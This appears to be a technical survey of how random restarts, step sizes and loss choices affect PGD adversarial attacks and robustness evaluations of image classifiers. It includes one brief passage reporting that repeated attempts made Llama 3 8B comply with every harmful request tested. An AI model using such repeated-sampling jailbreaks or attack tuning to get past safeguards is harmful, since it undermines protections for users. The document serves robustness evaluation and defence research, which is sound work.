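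In the long run, the failure rate depends only on the low end of the distribution of p. If p is evenly spread from 0.1 to 1, so that no image is very hard, about one image in four million survives 100 runs. Extending the range down to 0 raises that to one in 101. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to R^(−b). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. An even spread from 0 to 1 has b = 1. The last row of the table has b = 0.25, so halving the number of survivors takes 16 times as many runs.

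The theory was tested on language models solving maths problems and on attempts to get models to comply with harmful requests. Failures fell exponentially with the number of attempts on each task, but usually followed a power law across all tasks together. Against Llama 3 8B, failures fell much faster than a power law. Every harmful request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests to slow the decline.

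If each run has a probability p = 0.001 of breaking an image, ten runs break it 1% of the time, 1,000 runs 63% of the time and 3,000 runs 95% of the time. In a test with ten restarts, such an image is practically indistinguishable from one that no run can break. For the same reason, a flat success curve doesn't rule out images with a very small p. If doubling the number of runs from 100 to 200 breaks hardly any more images, few images have a p near 1/100. There could still be many with a p of one in a million, because the extra 100 runs would break only about one in 10,000 of them.

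*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) gives a measured example for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. A single 100-step run left accuracy at 57.2%. Marius Mosbach, an outside researcher, then ran 1,000 restarts of 100 steps on a subset of 1,000 test images and got 52.9%. If p had been spread evenly from 0 to 1 across images, accuracy would have been about 0.1%. This model is much closer to Model B, since most images broke in nearly every run or in almost none. The size of the 4.3-point drop is less certain, because a random sample of 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three points.

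### Estimating the curve from a limited number of runs

An attacker who has made n runs on an image can also estimate how likely k runs are to break it, for any k up to n. If c of the n runs succeeded, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With one success in ten runs, the estimate for k = 5 is 50%, because the successful run falls into half of all possible groups of five. Averaging the estimates over all images gives the expected worst case at k restarts. At k = 1 this is the average over restarts, and at k = n it is the observed worst case, so one set of runs yields the whole curve.

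A more obvious method is to estimate p as c/n and put it into the formula for repeated runs. With one success in ten runs, that gives 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, for five runs. This method gives answers that are too low on average, while the counting formula does not have this bias. If the true p is 0.1, five runs succeed 41% of the time, but the plug-in estimates from ten runs average only about 35%. The success curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the answer less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

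Computing the whole curve requires the result of every run, so an evaluator has to keep attacking images that are already broken. Attack code often drops an image after its first success to save computation. The recorded results then give the worst-case success and the first run's success rate, but not the average over all runs or the counts c.

The probability of at least one success in k runs has no unbiased estimate if the attacker has made only n runs and k is larger than n. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives this from a theorem by Kolmogorov. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the expected value of anything computed from the n outcomes is a polynomial in p of degree at most n. The probability of at least one success in k runs is a polynomial of degree k, so the two can be equal for every p only if n is at least k.

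Going further requires an assumption about how p varies between inputs. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit a mixture of Beta distributions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They tested it on language models answering maths and science questions, with 80 recorded attempts per question as the reference. Using ten attempts, they estimated the success rate averaged over every number of attempts from 1 to 60. The plug-in method was off by 5.13 percentage points on average and the fitted mixture by 2.86. They still recommend the counting formula when there are enough attempts to use it.

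Such extrapolation is riskier for PGD on robust models. A Beta distribution can concentrate near zero, but it puts no probability mass at exactly zero, so the fitted curve always predicts that the attack will eventually succeed on every image. Some images may have no adversarial example. Ten or 20 runs can't distinguish them from images with a very small p, and the forecast at 10,000 runs depends mostly on that distinction.

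### What zero successes rule out

If all R runs on an image fail, the chance p that a single run succeeds could still be as high as about 3/R, the 95% upper confidence limit. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)^R = 0.05, which gives the largest p at which R failures in a row would still happen at least 5% of the time.

| Failed runs, no successes | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
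| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |

The limits are weak. After 1,000 failures, a p of 0.3% is still barely plausible, and with that p another 1,000 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Each limit also applies to only one image. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence about 5,000 surviving images at once has to use about 11.5/R instead of 3/R.

Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten random starting points has worked well in earlier studies. As the first row of the table shows, ten runs reliably catch only images on which more than about a quarter of starts succeed, and they miss an image with p = 0.01 about 90% of the time. Ten restarts are a reasonable check that a result does not depend on one unlucky start, but they give little support for claiming that an image is safe.

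Even a p of exactly zero would not show that, because p describes only this version of PGD.

### Choosing a summary

Worst-case success is the relevant figure for a persistent attacker, who can keep restarting until a run succeeds. This takes 1/p runs on average, where p is the probability that a single run succeeds. For a white-box attacker, failed runs use only computation and can stay private. The worst case also gives the tightest upper bound on robust accuracy that the runs provide.

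The average success rate is the chance that the attack succeeds when the attacker has only one run per image. Attackers rarely face this limit in a security setting, but adversarial training usually uses one run per image. The average is also the right figure for comparing single runs of two versions of PGD.

Neither average nor worst-case success fully describes how reliable the attack is. One measure of reliability is the probability that k runs on the same image all succeed, which is p^k if each run succeeds with probability p. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses this measure for AI agents that repeat a task, and gives the unbiased estimate C(c, k)/C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n runs. Ten runs all succeed on 20% of the images for Model B, but on only about one image in ten million for Model A. An attack can therefore break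 most of a test set over ten restarts and still be very unreliable on any particular image.

The best single run seems to have little use when the runs differ only in their random starts. It takes as much computation as the worst case and, on a large test set, its success rate is roughly the average plus a small gain from chance. The best run is more informative if each run uses a different attack, such as PGD with another loss. Even then, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst case separately for each input. This avoids an inconclusive comparison in which one defence does better against one attack and a second defence does better against another.

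They add that the best single attack often comes very close to the per-input worst case. This can happen with different attacks if one of them dominates, but with restarts of the same attack on many images, it can happen only if the average is also close to the worst case, which means p is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every image.

Two models' worst-case figures are comparable only if R and the other attack settings are the same. But a mismatch doesn't undermine the conclusion that one model is more robust if that model faced the stronger attack. The pre-trained model that kept 52.9% accuracy after 1,000 restarts was 7.1 points ahead of a baseline tested with a weaker attack. Using the stronger attack on the baseline could only have widened the gap.

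### Other things called "average" and "worst case"

Some defences add random noise each time they classify an image, so the same image can get different answers and repeated tests can find errors without any search. A model that labels an unaltered image correctly 99% of the time will get it wrong at least once in 100 tries with probability 63%. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), which proposes a randomised classifier that can refuse to answer, warns that a careless series of attacks lowers measured accuracy in this way. For such defences, worst-case success over restarts would include errors caused by the noise as well as those found from better starting points.

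Some attackers can exploit the lucky noise. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, studied an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into majority votes, as a defence called randomised smoothing does. If each vote is correct with probability q, then T votes are all correct with probability q^T. The randomised model's accuracy fell as the attacker kept trying, while the accuracy of a version that reused the same noise stayed level.

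Noise can also make each PGD run weaker, because the gradient is computed with one draw of the noise and the final test uses another. Lucas and colleagues attacked DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Random noise can thus make a defence look too strong in a single run, but too weak over many runs. Carlini and colleagues advise estimating each gradient from several draws and testing the attack with the randomness fixed. An evaluator can then reclassify each adversarial example with fresh noise and report how often it still works.

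A phrase such as "mean over five seeds" is ambiguous because seeds, the numbers that initialise a random-number generator, can be used in either the attack or the training. If they set the attack's starting points, the figure is an average over restarts. If they were used to train five separate networks, it reflects variation in training. Taking each image's worst case across those five networks would not measure the attack's success against any one of them, because an image could count as broken when only one network mislabels it.

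*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) uses "avg" and "max" to summarize errors across kinds of image change, rather than across restarts. The attacker can change an image in several ways, such as adding small ℓ∞ noise or rotating it slightly. The "avg" error is the mean of the error rates for each kind of change. The "max" error is the error rate when the attacker picks the most damaging kind for each image. If two kinds of change each cause errors on 40% of the images, "avg" is 40%, and "max" is between 40% and 80%, depending on how much the two sets of images overlap.

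The arithmetic resembles that for restarts, but the threat model is different. Restarts search the same allowed set again, whereas adding another kind of change enlarges the set. If the search were perfect, every run would give the same result, so average and worst-case success over restarts would be equal, but the gap between "avg" and "max" would remain. Tramèr and Boneh also use "avg" to mean training on adversarial examples of every kind for each image, and "max" to mean training only on the strongest one.

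## Evidence from thousands of restarts on the same input

Running PGD thousands of times on one image shows how much the result depends on the starting point. Mądry and colleagues did this in 2017 for five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. They drew 100,000 random starting points around each image and continued every run until its loss stopped rising. They tested both normally trained and adversarially trained networks.

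For each image and network, the final losses formed a tight cluster with no outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

For each image, though, the runs reached many separate loss peaks of about the same height. The end points were about as far from each other as random points in the allowed set. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, two random points are typically about 1.42 apart, and no allowed point is more than 1.74 from the original image. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

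### The "universal first-order adversary"

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order attack. First-order attacks use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. From random starts, PGD reaches many different peaks of the loss.
2. These peaks all have nearly the same height.
3. If gradients led easily to a much higher peak, some of the 100,000 runs would have found it.
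4. Other first-order attacks use the same kind of information, so they won't find much higher peaks either.
5. Nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning is first-order, so these are the attacks that matter in practice.

If all this is right, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack. Mądry and colleagues compare this to cryptography, where a system only has to resist attackers with realistic computing power.

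The experiment directly supports the claims about the peaks, but only for ten images. For each image, none of the 100,000 runs was an outlier, so with 95% confidence, at most about 0.003% of starting points lead to a much higher peak. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher peaks may exist, and claim only that first-order methods would struggle to find them.

The inference from PGD to all first-order attacks is the weakest. An attack with momentum or carefully chosen starting points may reach local maxima that random starts rarely find, and an attack with another loss maximizes a different function. In support of the inference, Mądry and colleagues report that their PGD-trained networks also resisted other attacks. For example, their CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps on the margin loss, slightly above the 45.8% under ordinary PGD. However, a black-box search that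 uses no gradients later beat PGD on their MNIST network.

The paper's results also show that restarts can matter. Running the attack 20 times instead of once lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps per run, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100. In the 40-step test, about 2.8% of the images therefore withstood the first run but not a later one. This can happen even when the losses are tightly clustered, because a small rise in cross-entropy, such as from 0.68 to 0.75, can change the predicted label.

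### Logit pairing

The conjecture made PGD look like a sufficient test for new defences. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, cited it when they proposed three ways of training networks through their logits:

- Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty for any difference between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version.
- Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to random pairs of unaltered training images, which usually belong to different classes.
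- Logit squeezing penalises large logits.

For a batch of m images, the adversarial version adds this term to the training loss:

λ · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖z(xᵢ) − z(x̃ᵢ)‖²

Here z(xᵢ) is the list of logits for image i, x̃ᵢ is the adversarial version of that image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Logit squeezing penalizes the logits themselves instead of the difference. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) writes its penalty for one image as (λ/2)‖z(x)‖².

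Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing need no adversarial examples, so they take almost no more compute than ordinary training, while adversarial training with K-step attacks takes roughly K times as much. Kannan and colleagues got their best results with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing by also adding random noise to the training images. On MNIST, logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under a single run of a 40-step attack, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. On ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing kept 27.9% accuracy under targeted attacks of at most ten steps, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training.

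Small logits do not make a model robust by themselves, because rescaling them changes none of its answers. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, explain what else has to happen. If the logits changed linearly with the input, the smallest ℓ∞ change that turns label y into label i would be

(z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_i‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Shrinking the logits reduces the numerator, so it helps only if the gradients shrink even more. Shafahi and colleagues found that noise during training was essential for this. One squeezed MNIST network trained without noise had 0.00% accuracy under 40-step PGD, while a similar one trained with noise had 76.08%. But the formula uses gradients at the original image, and the surface can be flat there and steep a short distance away.

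Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) soon undermined the ImageNet result for adversarial logit pairing. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, they raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the released test code, and accuracy dropped significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of images. They attributed these results to longer runs and did not mention restarts. In their plots, the loss surface was sometimes "bumpier" than an ordinary network's, and PGD took more steps to converge. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from different, unreleased models.

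### 10,000 restarts on MNIST

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three methods with far more restarts. No one had released models for clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, so they trained their own, along with ordinary and adversarially trained networks for comparison. They attacked 1,000 random test images per network. They found better attack settings with a grid search over step size and number of steps, ran the attack repeatedly with those settings, and reported the worst case over restarts.

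The table gives accuracy on MNIST at the usual limit of 0.3, or 76.5 pixel levels. The step sizes are also in pixel levels.

| Training method | 40 steps of 2.55, one run | 200 steps of 50, one run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
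| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training plus adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

For logit squeezing, better attack settings lowered accuracy by 31.6 points, and restarts lowered it by another 34.0. For adversarial training, the drops were 2.5 and 4.7 points. Restarts succeeded on 87% of the images that the tuned single run had failed on for the logit-squeezing network, but on only 5% for the adversarially trained one.

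The restarts took far more compute than the better settings. Not counting the grid search, the better settings raised the number of forward-backward passes per image from 40 to 200. The restarts raised it to as many as 2 million, or 2 billion for the 1,000 images.

This split between tuning and restarts depends on the order in which Mosbach and colleagues applied them. They did not report 10,000 runs at the default settings, and those runs might have broken many of the same images. Tuning may also have some of the same effect as a restart, because a step of 50 levels covers about a third of the widest possible range for a pixel, so a single run can jump out of a poor basin of attraction.

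Restarts also reversed the ranking of two networks on this sample of 1,000 images. Adversarial training plus adversarial logit pairing was 1.1 points ahead of adversarial training alone after a single run, but 2.3 points behind after restarts. With so few images, both gaps could be due to chance in which images were chosen.

Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final losses of 10,000 runs on individual images, this time for the network trained with clean logit pairing. On some images, only runs from a good starting point pushed the loss above 2.30, which guarantees a wrong answer.

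Slices through the loss surface often contained many local peaks, which may explain this result. The slices are only a rough guide, because each shows two random directions in a 784-dimensional input space. The MNIST network trained with adversarial logit pairing alone had a peak at the original image in these slices, yet it kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack.

SPSA, a common check for gradient masking, estimates gradients by testing random changes to the input. It reduced the squeezed network's accuracy to 54.1%, exposing some of the weakness that default PGD had missed, but a single run of tuned PGD reduced it further, so SPSA alone would have understated the problem. Kanai and colleagues interpret the work of Mosbach and colleagues as evidence that logit squeezing mostly masks gradients, though they add that it still seems to improve robustness slightly against attacks that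 use no gradients.

### Fewer restarts on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Mosbach and colleagues used a limit of 16 pixel levels, twice the standard one, and up to 100 runs.

| Training method | 10 steps of 2, one run | 400 steps of 4, one run | 400 steps of 4, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
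| Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial training plus adversarial logit pairing | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |

Here tuning accounted for most of the attack's improvement, and restarts changed the results for most networks by about a point. The default attack was particularly weak because its ten steps of 2 levels cannot cross the full allowed range of 32 levels.

A one-point drop is also a larger share of the remaining images when few are left. On the adversarially trained network, 100 restarts broke 12% of the images that had survived the tuned single run, while on MNIST, 10,000 restarts broke only 5% of the survivors. The limits and datasets differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restarts, but it shows that a small drop in points doesn't necessarily mean that restarts rarely succeed on the remaining images.

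The relative effects of tuning and restarts varied again on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 pictures in 200 classes. Kannan and colleagues had released a network trained on it with adversarial logit pairing. With random target labels, tuning lowered this network's accuracy from 31.8% to 10.0%, and 100 restarts lowered it to 3.6%. In another test, the target was the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Tuning then lowered the accuracy of a network trained half on adversarial examples by only 0.4 percentage points, while restarts lowered it by 3.7. An evaluator therefore can't assume that tuning will make restarts unnecessary.

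Mosbach and colleagues concluded that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing offer no real robustness, while adversarial logit pairing may offer some, though much less than Kannan and colleagues had claimed. Shafahi and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2019 that logit squeezing or label smoothing, combined with noise, could replace adversarial training. They reported about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under iterative white-box attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training. Their figures do not directly contradict the 1.7% that Mosbach and colleagues found, because they used the standard limit of 8 levels rather than 16. But the MNIST results give good reason to distrust a squeezed network's high score until someone has attacked it with many restarts.

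### Why both experiments can be right

The small number of images is a better explanation than a shortage of restarts for why Mądry and colleagues found no outliers, since they used ten times as many runs per image as Mosbach and colleagues. On the adversarially trained MNIST network that Mosbach and colleagues tested, 4.7% of the images withstood one tuned run but were misclassified in a later one. If such images are equally common elsewhere, a random sample of five would include none 79% of the time.

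The networks also differed. Mądry and colleagues tested none with logit pairing, and restarts had by far the largest effect on networks of that kind. Unlike adversarial training, logit squeezing doesn't involve searching for high points on the loss surface, so it can plausibly make the surface harder to climb without removing those points.

One group plotted a histogram of final losses, which shows what a typical run achieves on one image. The other measured worst-case accuracy over restarts, which depends on the most successful run for each of 1,000 images. Final losses can cluster on most images even if a few images have rare starting points from which the attack succeeds.

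If "PGD" means one run with default settings, the logit-squeezing result refutes the conjecture. If it allows any step size and any number of restarts, the experiment is consistent with the conjecture, because the strongest attack that Mosbach and colleagues used was PGD and they did not show that another first-order method beats it. But passing a short PGD test is then weak evidence that a network is robust.

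### Restart studies from 2025 and 2026

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, repeated a local search on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with up to 1,000 random seeds per image. The search uses only the model's output probabilities. It raises random pixel values until the label changes, then shrinks each change as far as it can. Different seeds produced different perturbations of the same image, and for many images their quality also varied.

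That fits the finding of many separate peaks, but it is weak evidence against the peaks being equally high. The search stops raising the loss as soon as the label changes, so its end points are not peaks of the loss in Mądry and colleagues' sense. The evidence is also weak because the target networks were undefended.

Attackers who can run thousands of restarts may want some of them to build on earlier results. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Adversarial Attack Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025) describes an entry with 150 rounds of 20 parallel runs, 3,000 in total. Each main run took 2,500 steps. Step sizes were drawn at random from a range that shrank from round to round. Some runs started from random mixtures of the original data and the best result so far, whereas an ordinary restart discards earlier progress. The entry won, but that alone does not show how much the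 extra runs contributed.

Several studies use a few restarts to check whether a comparison between models holds up:

- *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) first reported average success over several runs, then gave each input three random starts. Success rates rose, but networks with differential attention, a variant of a standard component of image models, remained at least as vulnerable overall as those without it.
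- *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 encoders, networks that turn inputs into numerical features, by a measure based on ten-step PGD. The rankings with one and five restarts had a correlation above 0.97.
- *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) attacked the observations of software agents that plan routes around each other. Taking the worst of five restarts lowered their success rates by 3 to 8 points, and the best defence kept its lead. With 30 episodes per restart, one episode is worth 3.3 points, so these drops are small in absolute terms and hard to measure precisely.

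These checks suggest that a large gap between models usually remains with a few restarts, but they provide little evidence about images on which only one start in a thousand succeeds.

For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the curve flattens early. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, going from 5 to 20 restarts lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, a method that reuses adversarial examples from earlier in training, measured the effect of extra restarts and extra steps on the same network:

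| Passes per image | Accuracy with restarts of 40 steps | Accuracy with one longer run |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 52.23% | 52.23% |
| 200 | 51.94% | 52.13% |
| 400 | 51.86% | not tested |
| 500 | not tested | 52.10% |
| 800 | 51.82% | not tested |
| 1,000 | not tested | 52.10% |

At 200 passes, restarts had lowered accuracy by only 0.29 points, and a longer run had lowered it by only 0.10. In the 1,000-restart test of the pre-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell by 4.3 points, a larger but less certain drop.

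Mahdi and colleagues took the flat curves as a sign that PGD was fully effective, with no gradient masking, but other attacks lowered accuracy further in their main results. On a longer-trained version of the network, 40-step PGD on the cross-entropy loss with five restarts left accuracy at 52.97%. PGD with 40 steps on the margin loss lowered it to 50.89%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 49.79%. Changing the loss thus reduced accuracy by about 2.1 more points, roughly five times the reduction from going from one restart to 20 in the table.

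## Variants that get more from each run

Besides the loss, researchers have tried to improve PGD by changing the step size, the label a run aims for and the point it starts from. Most of these variants take one forward-backward pass per step, like plain PGD, so counting passes is a fair way to compare them.

### Step sizes that adapt or vary

A fixed step size is a compromise, because large steps jump over peaks and small ones settle on whichever peak is nearest. Croce and Hein add two complaints. Plain PGD proceeds in the same way whether it has 25 steps or 1,000, and it does not react when the loss stops rising. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, begins with steps that can cross the whole allowed set and halves them when progress stalls. Each update has two parts:

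z = P(x_k + η · sign(g))

x_{k+1} = P(x_k + 0.75 · (z − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_{k−1}))

Here x_k is the altered image after k steps, g is the gradient of the loss at that point, η is the current step size, and P is the projection. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second line takes three quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, which gives the search momentum. The step size starts at 2ε, which is 16 pixel levels at the standard CIFAR-10 limit.

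Auto-PGD reviews the step size at checkpoints. In a 100-step run, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the search has a long time to explore before the reviews become frequent. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint of a 100-step run, that means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
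- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

The second condition is meant to catch cycles. A loss that rises for four steps and drops back on the fifth passes the first test without making overall progress. After each halving, the search does a kind of restart from the point with the highest loss so far instead of a random one.

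The checkpoints are set as fractions of the total length, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run differ from a 100-step run. In Croce and Hein's tests, longer runs raised the loss more slowly but ended at a higher loss. Fixed-step runs with momentum levelled off at lower losses for all seven step sizes tested.

In their main comparison, Croce and Hein attacked 43 defended models with Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD, all run for the same number of steps. The six versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss.

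This is a demanding test because finding the best of six versions for each model takes six times as many passes. The average gain was small. With cross-entropy, the strongest single version, momentum with steps of ε/4, left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Auto-PGD's main benefit may be that it needs no step-size tuning. Where it lost, the best fixed step was mostly 2ε, on models with masked gradients. Large steps probably work better than small ones on such models, and Auto-PGD shrinks its steps when they stop raising the loss.

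Auto-PGD is still in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a new defence, describes it in detail and relies on RobustBench for comparisons. Trying two step sizes is a cruder way to avoid depending on one. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* runs every restart at both ε/4 and ε/10, so its "PGD-10×5" means ten runs of ten steps, not the five runs the label suggests. It pools these runs with a one-step attack.

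*WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) makes the step size random instead. At each step, every number in the image gets its own step size, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2a, where a is the chosen average. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD with fixed steps often gets stuck in a cycle. Random steps make an exact cycle very unlikely and need no extra passes through the network.

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on the adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues had released. The table gives accuracy under attack:

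| Dataset and attack length | Plain PGD | WITCHcraft |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one run of 20 steps | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10, one run of 100 steps | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ten runs of 20 steps | 45.21% | not reported |
| MNIST, one run of 100 steps | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST, one run of 500 steps | 91.91% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, WITCHcraft's gain over plain PGD fell from 1.12 points at 20 steps to 0.09 at 100, although Chiang and colleagues say the advantage grows with the number of steps. Randomness therefore seems mostly to speed up a short search. On MNIST, the gain stayed between 0.8 and 0.9 points. In a separate 40-step MNIST test, WITCHcraft did better at every average step size than plain PGD did at any fixed step size. It still does not replace restarts on MNIST, where 20 runs of 100 steps had lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 89.3%.

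### Losses that track the decision

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that rescaling the logits could not disrupt. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the correct label has a logit of 10 and the next two labels have 8 and 3. The loss is −2/7, or about −0.29. Adding 5 to every logit leaves it unchanged, and so does multiplying every logit by 100. It lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive once the model is wrong.

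The denominator also affects which points the attack moves towards. If the third logit were 7 instead of 3, the loss would be −2/3, although the correct label's lead would still be 2. The attack can therefore raise the loss by lowering the third logit as well as by raising the second. This favours points where only one other label is close to overtaking the correct one. The formula needs at least three labels, so it does not work for a binary classifier.

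Over the same 43 models, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. DLR's main advantage over the margin loss is that it fails less badly. The margin loss was as much as 21 points behind DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points ahead. Cross-entropy can fail completely, as it did on one CIFAR-10 model that kept 89.48% accuracy under a 100-step Auto-PGD run with cross-entropy but 0.49% under five runs with DLR. On models trained for the ℓ2 limit, the choice among the three losses made little difference.

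The targeted margin loss has a different problem because it compares the target label only with whichever other label is currently highest. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) describes a run on a CIFAR-10 image in which labels 8 and 9 alternated as the highest. Each time the attack pushed one down, the other rose, and the target, label 7, never became the highest. Such alternation was common on two adversarially trained networks, where 226 and 265 of 512 images had some perturbation limit at which the prediction switched to the same label ten times or more.

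Their minimal-difference loss, which the attacker minimises, counts every label that is ahead of the target t:

MD = Σ_i max(0, z_i + 10⁻¹⁵ − z_t)

The tiny constant makes ties add to the loss. If the target has a logit of 2.0 and the other classes have logits of 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0, the loss is 3.0 + 2.9 = 5.9, and its gradient pushes down both the 5.0 and the 4.9. The margin loss would be 3.0, and its gradient would push down only the 5.0.

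Lin and colleagues compared losses by running each with Auto-PGD, so their results don't measure the gain over plain PGD. They used 100 steps, seven CIFAR-10 models, a perturbation limit of 16 pixel levels and 20 random starts per image, and averaged over the starts. Attacks using the minimal-difference loss found 0.6% to 4.5% more targeted adversarial examples than those using the best of cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR. They also missed some examples that attacks using the other losses found. On one network, out of 10,000 attempts, they succeeded on average 363 times where attacks using the margin loss failed, and failed 86 times where those attacks succeeded.

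The loss has no obvious use when any error counts as success, because the attacker only needs one wrong label to score higher than the correct one, even if a third label scores higher still.

The same paper also changes the projection. Constrained Gradient Descent lets the perturbation leave the allowed set temporarily and adds a penalty for the squared distance by which each number exceeds its range. The penalty's weight increases during the run. This method produced 0.3% to 1.3% more targeted examples than Auto-PGD with the minimal-difference loss, but it depends on a threshold that Lin and colleagues tuned for each defence, and someone testing a new defence would have to repeat that search. The best starting value was 1.5ε for most models, 5ε for one and 8ε for the ImageNet models.

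In 2020, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, addressed the first few steps of a run, which can commit the search to the wrong label. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) maximises

max_{i≠y} p_i − p_y + λ · ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖²

where p(x) is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the labels. The first two terms are a margin between probabilities instead of logits. The last term rewards any movement of the output away from its value on the original image, and its weight λ falls steadily to zero during the run. While λ is large, the loss surface is smoother, and labels whose probability has already changed a lot have more influence on the next step. By the end, the attack is maximising the margin alone.

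Taking the margin between probabilities makes a difference of its own. If r is the leading wrong label, the gradient of p_r − p_y is

p_r (1 + p_y − p_r)(∇z_r − ∇z_y) + Σ_{k≠y,r} p_k (p_y − p_r)(∇z_k − ∇z_y)

When the correct label is far ahead, every wrong label contributes, much as with cross-entropy. As p_r approaches p_y, the sum shrinks to zero and only the leading rival matters, as with the margin loss on logits. The attack therefore pushes toward several wrong labels early on and concentrates on one near the decision boundary.

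Sriramanan and colleagues tested ten defended CIFAR-10 models with runs of 100 steps. Four of them are in the table, with their accuracy under attack:

| Model | Plain PGD, 1 run | Auto-PGD with DLR, 5 runs | GAMA, 1 run | GAMA, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 53.49% | 52.64% | 50.04% | 49.81% |
| With pre-training | 57.58% | 56.96% | 55.24% | 55.11% |
| With extra unlabelled data | 61.86% | 60.64% | 59.81% | 59.65% |
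| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 55.60% | 54.04% | 53.29% | 53.17% |

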